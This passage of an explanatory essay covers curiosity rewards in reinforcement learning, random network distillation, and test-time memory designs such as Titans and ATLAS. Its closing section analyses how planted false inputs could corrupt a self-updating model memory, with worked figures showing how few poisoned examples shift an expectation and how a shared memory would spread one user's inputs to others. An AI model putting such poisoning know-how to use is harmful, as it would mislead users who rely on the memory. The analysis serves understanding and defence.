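In the Rescorla-Wagner example, the squared errors are 1, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26. The rewards are the drops between them, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.15, which shrink toward zero as the agent learns. An agent that already forecasts 0.5 for a coin gets zero reward from the start.

In practice the agent has to measure its progress from noisy results. Suppose it improves its forecast for the coin from 0.6 to 0.5. Its average squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.25, but at a forecast of 0.6 the squared error on a single flip is either 0.16 or 0.36. The agent would need about 400 flips to reduce the random variation in its average to half the size of the improvement. In a complex environment, it would have to do this in a huge number of places.

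The agent can also make no progress at first on a task it could eventually learn, if its predictions improve only after long practice. And what it learns may be useless. For example, if a television showed a new still picture every few minutes, the agent could keep making progress forever by learning each picture in turn.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes exploration in the presence of such televisions as an open problem and proposes a new reward based on learning progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* has the network estimate the irreducible error and gives the agent no reward for that part. An agent that expected an error of 0.25 on each coin flip would then get no reward from the coin. But it would have to learn those estimates too, and the noise could still distract it until it did.

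### Random network distillation

Burda and other colleagues proposed a different repair in 2018. They gave the agent a network f with random weights that never change, and trained a second network g to copy its output. The reward for seeing a view x is

reward = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The agent now only has to compute f(x) for the current view x, rather than predict what will happen next, and f always gives the same output for the same view. This completely solves the problem with the coin, because there are only two views, heads and tails, and after a few flips g matches f on both, even though the next flip is still unpredictable.

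Static is harder because the television almost never shows the same picture twice, so g can do well only by generalising from the static it has already seen.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a maze where the agent carried the television. At each step it could turn left, turn right, move forward or watch. Random network distillation still gave its highest rewards for watching. Adding a memory of past surprises made the agent's reward depend on whether the surprise itself was new. This reduced the distraction but didn't remove it. Only the version with this memory did better than an agent with no curiosity reward, and only moderately.

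Another option is to count how often the agent has been in each situation and reward it for reaching rare ones. This works only where situations repeat, and with static every count would stay at one.

### Memories that store what is surprising

Most language models stop learning before release. Some newer designs keep changing while they read, and prediction error determines how much. *Titans* (2025), by researchers at Google, describes a model that uses ordinary attention for a limited window of recent text and a separate neural network as its long-term memory, whose weights change as text comes in. The model measures surprise by the gradient of the memory's loss, so text that the memory handles badly changes it more. The researchers report that the model can work with more than 2 million tokens.

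The simplest memory of this kind is a table of weights M that should return a value v when given a key k, a list of numbers of length 1. If the loss is ½‖Mk − v‖², one gradient step with learning rate α changes the memory's answer to

new answer = old answer + α(v − old answer)

which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule again. With α at 0.2, a fact that the memory already returns correctly changes nothing, and a completely new one moves the answer a fifth of the way.

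An important event may be surprising only at its start. *ATLAS* (2025), a later memory design, explains that earlier work therefore divided surprise into a momentary part, from the current input, and a past part, carried over from earlier inputs. If half of each change to the memory carries over to the next step, a surprise that causes a change of 0.2 is followed by changes of 0.1, 0.05 and so on, even if the following text is entirely predictable. The total approaches 0.4, twice the original change.

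Outsiders have had difficulty checking the design. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

### How chosen inputs could corrupt a memory

A memory that learns most from surprising text has a problem like the curious agent's. A page of random characters is hard to predict, so it can change the memory's weights even though it contains nothing worth keeping. False statements are a more serious risk because someone can write them on purpose. Developers who retrain a model on attacks, as KataGo's did, can inspect the examples first, but they have no chance to do this when a memory updates itself while reading.

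Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a few false inputs could outweigh thousands of true ones. Suppose a memory has been updated on thousands of true examples with an outcome of 1, so its expectation is almost exactly 1. An attacker then supplies examples with an outcome of 0. If α is 0.2, the expectation falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Four false examples bring it below one half, however many true ones came before. It then takes 19 true examples to bring the expectation back above 0.99.

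A system that gave all its examples equal weight would change its expectation much more slowly. After 1,000 true examples, four false ones would lower its expectation only to 0.996. But if the world changed, it would need 1,000 new examples to get halfway to the right answer. Any system that adapts quickly to real changes will also adapt quickly to false examples, unless it has another way to tell them apart.

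An attacker might instead mix false examples into a steady stream of true ones. The effect depends on how strongly the size of the error affects the size of the correction. With corrections in proportion to the error, the expectation settles near the true share of the examples, which is 0.9 if 10% are false. Now suppose the system gives surprising inputs extra weight, so that corrections are proportional to the squared error. If a share q of the examples is false, the upward and downward pushes on the expectation v balance when

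(1 − q)(1 − v)² = q × v²

With q at 0.1, v is 0.75. The next table also includes a rule that makes every correction the same small size.

| Size of correction | Expectation with 1% false | Expectation with 10% false |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Proportional to the error | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Proportional to the squared error | 0.91 | 0.75 |

With the squared error, an attacker who controls 1% of the examples lowers the expectation by 9 points instead of 1. Titans' memory is more complicated than any of these rules, so the figures can't be used to predict how it would respond to an attack.

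Limiting the size of each correction protects against a minority of false examples, but it also prevents the system from learning about real exceptions. If the 10% are true, and the outcome really is 0 one time in ten, the correct expectation is 0.9, but the system with equal corrections stays close to 1. A rare fact and a planted falsehood can produce errors of the same size, so the system can't distinguish them by the error alone.

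How long the damage lasts depends on when the memory is reset. *ATLAS* notes that with such memories, typically nothing carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. A false document could then affect only the session in which the model read it. If a company kept one memory running for all its users, one user's inputs could change everyone else's answers, and clearing the memory would also erase what it had correctly learned.
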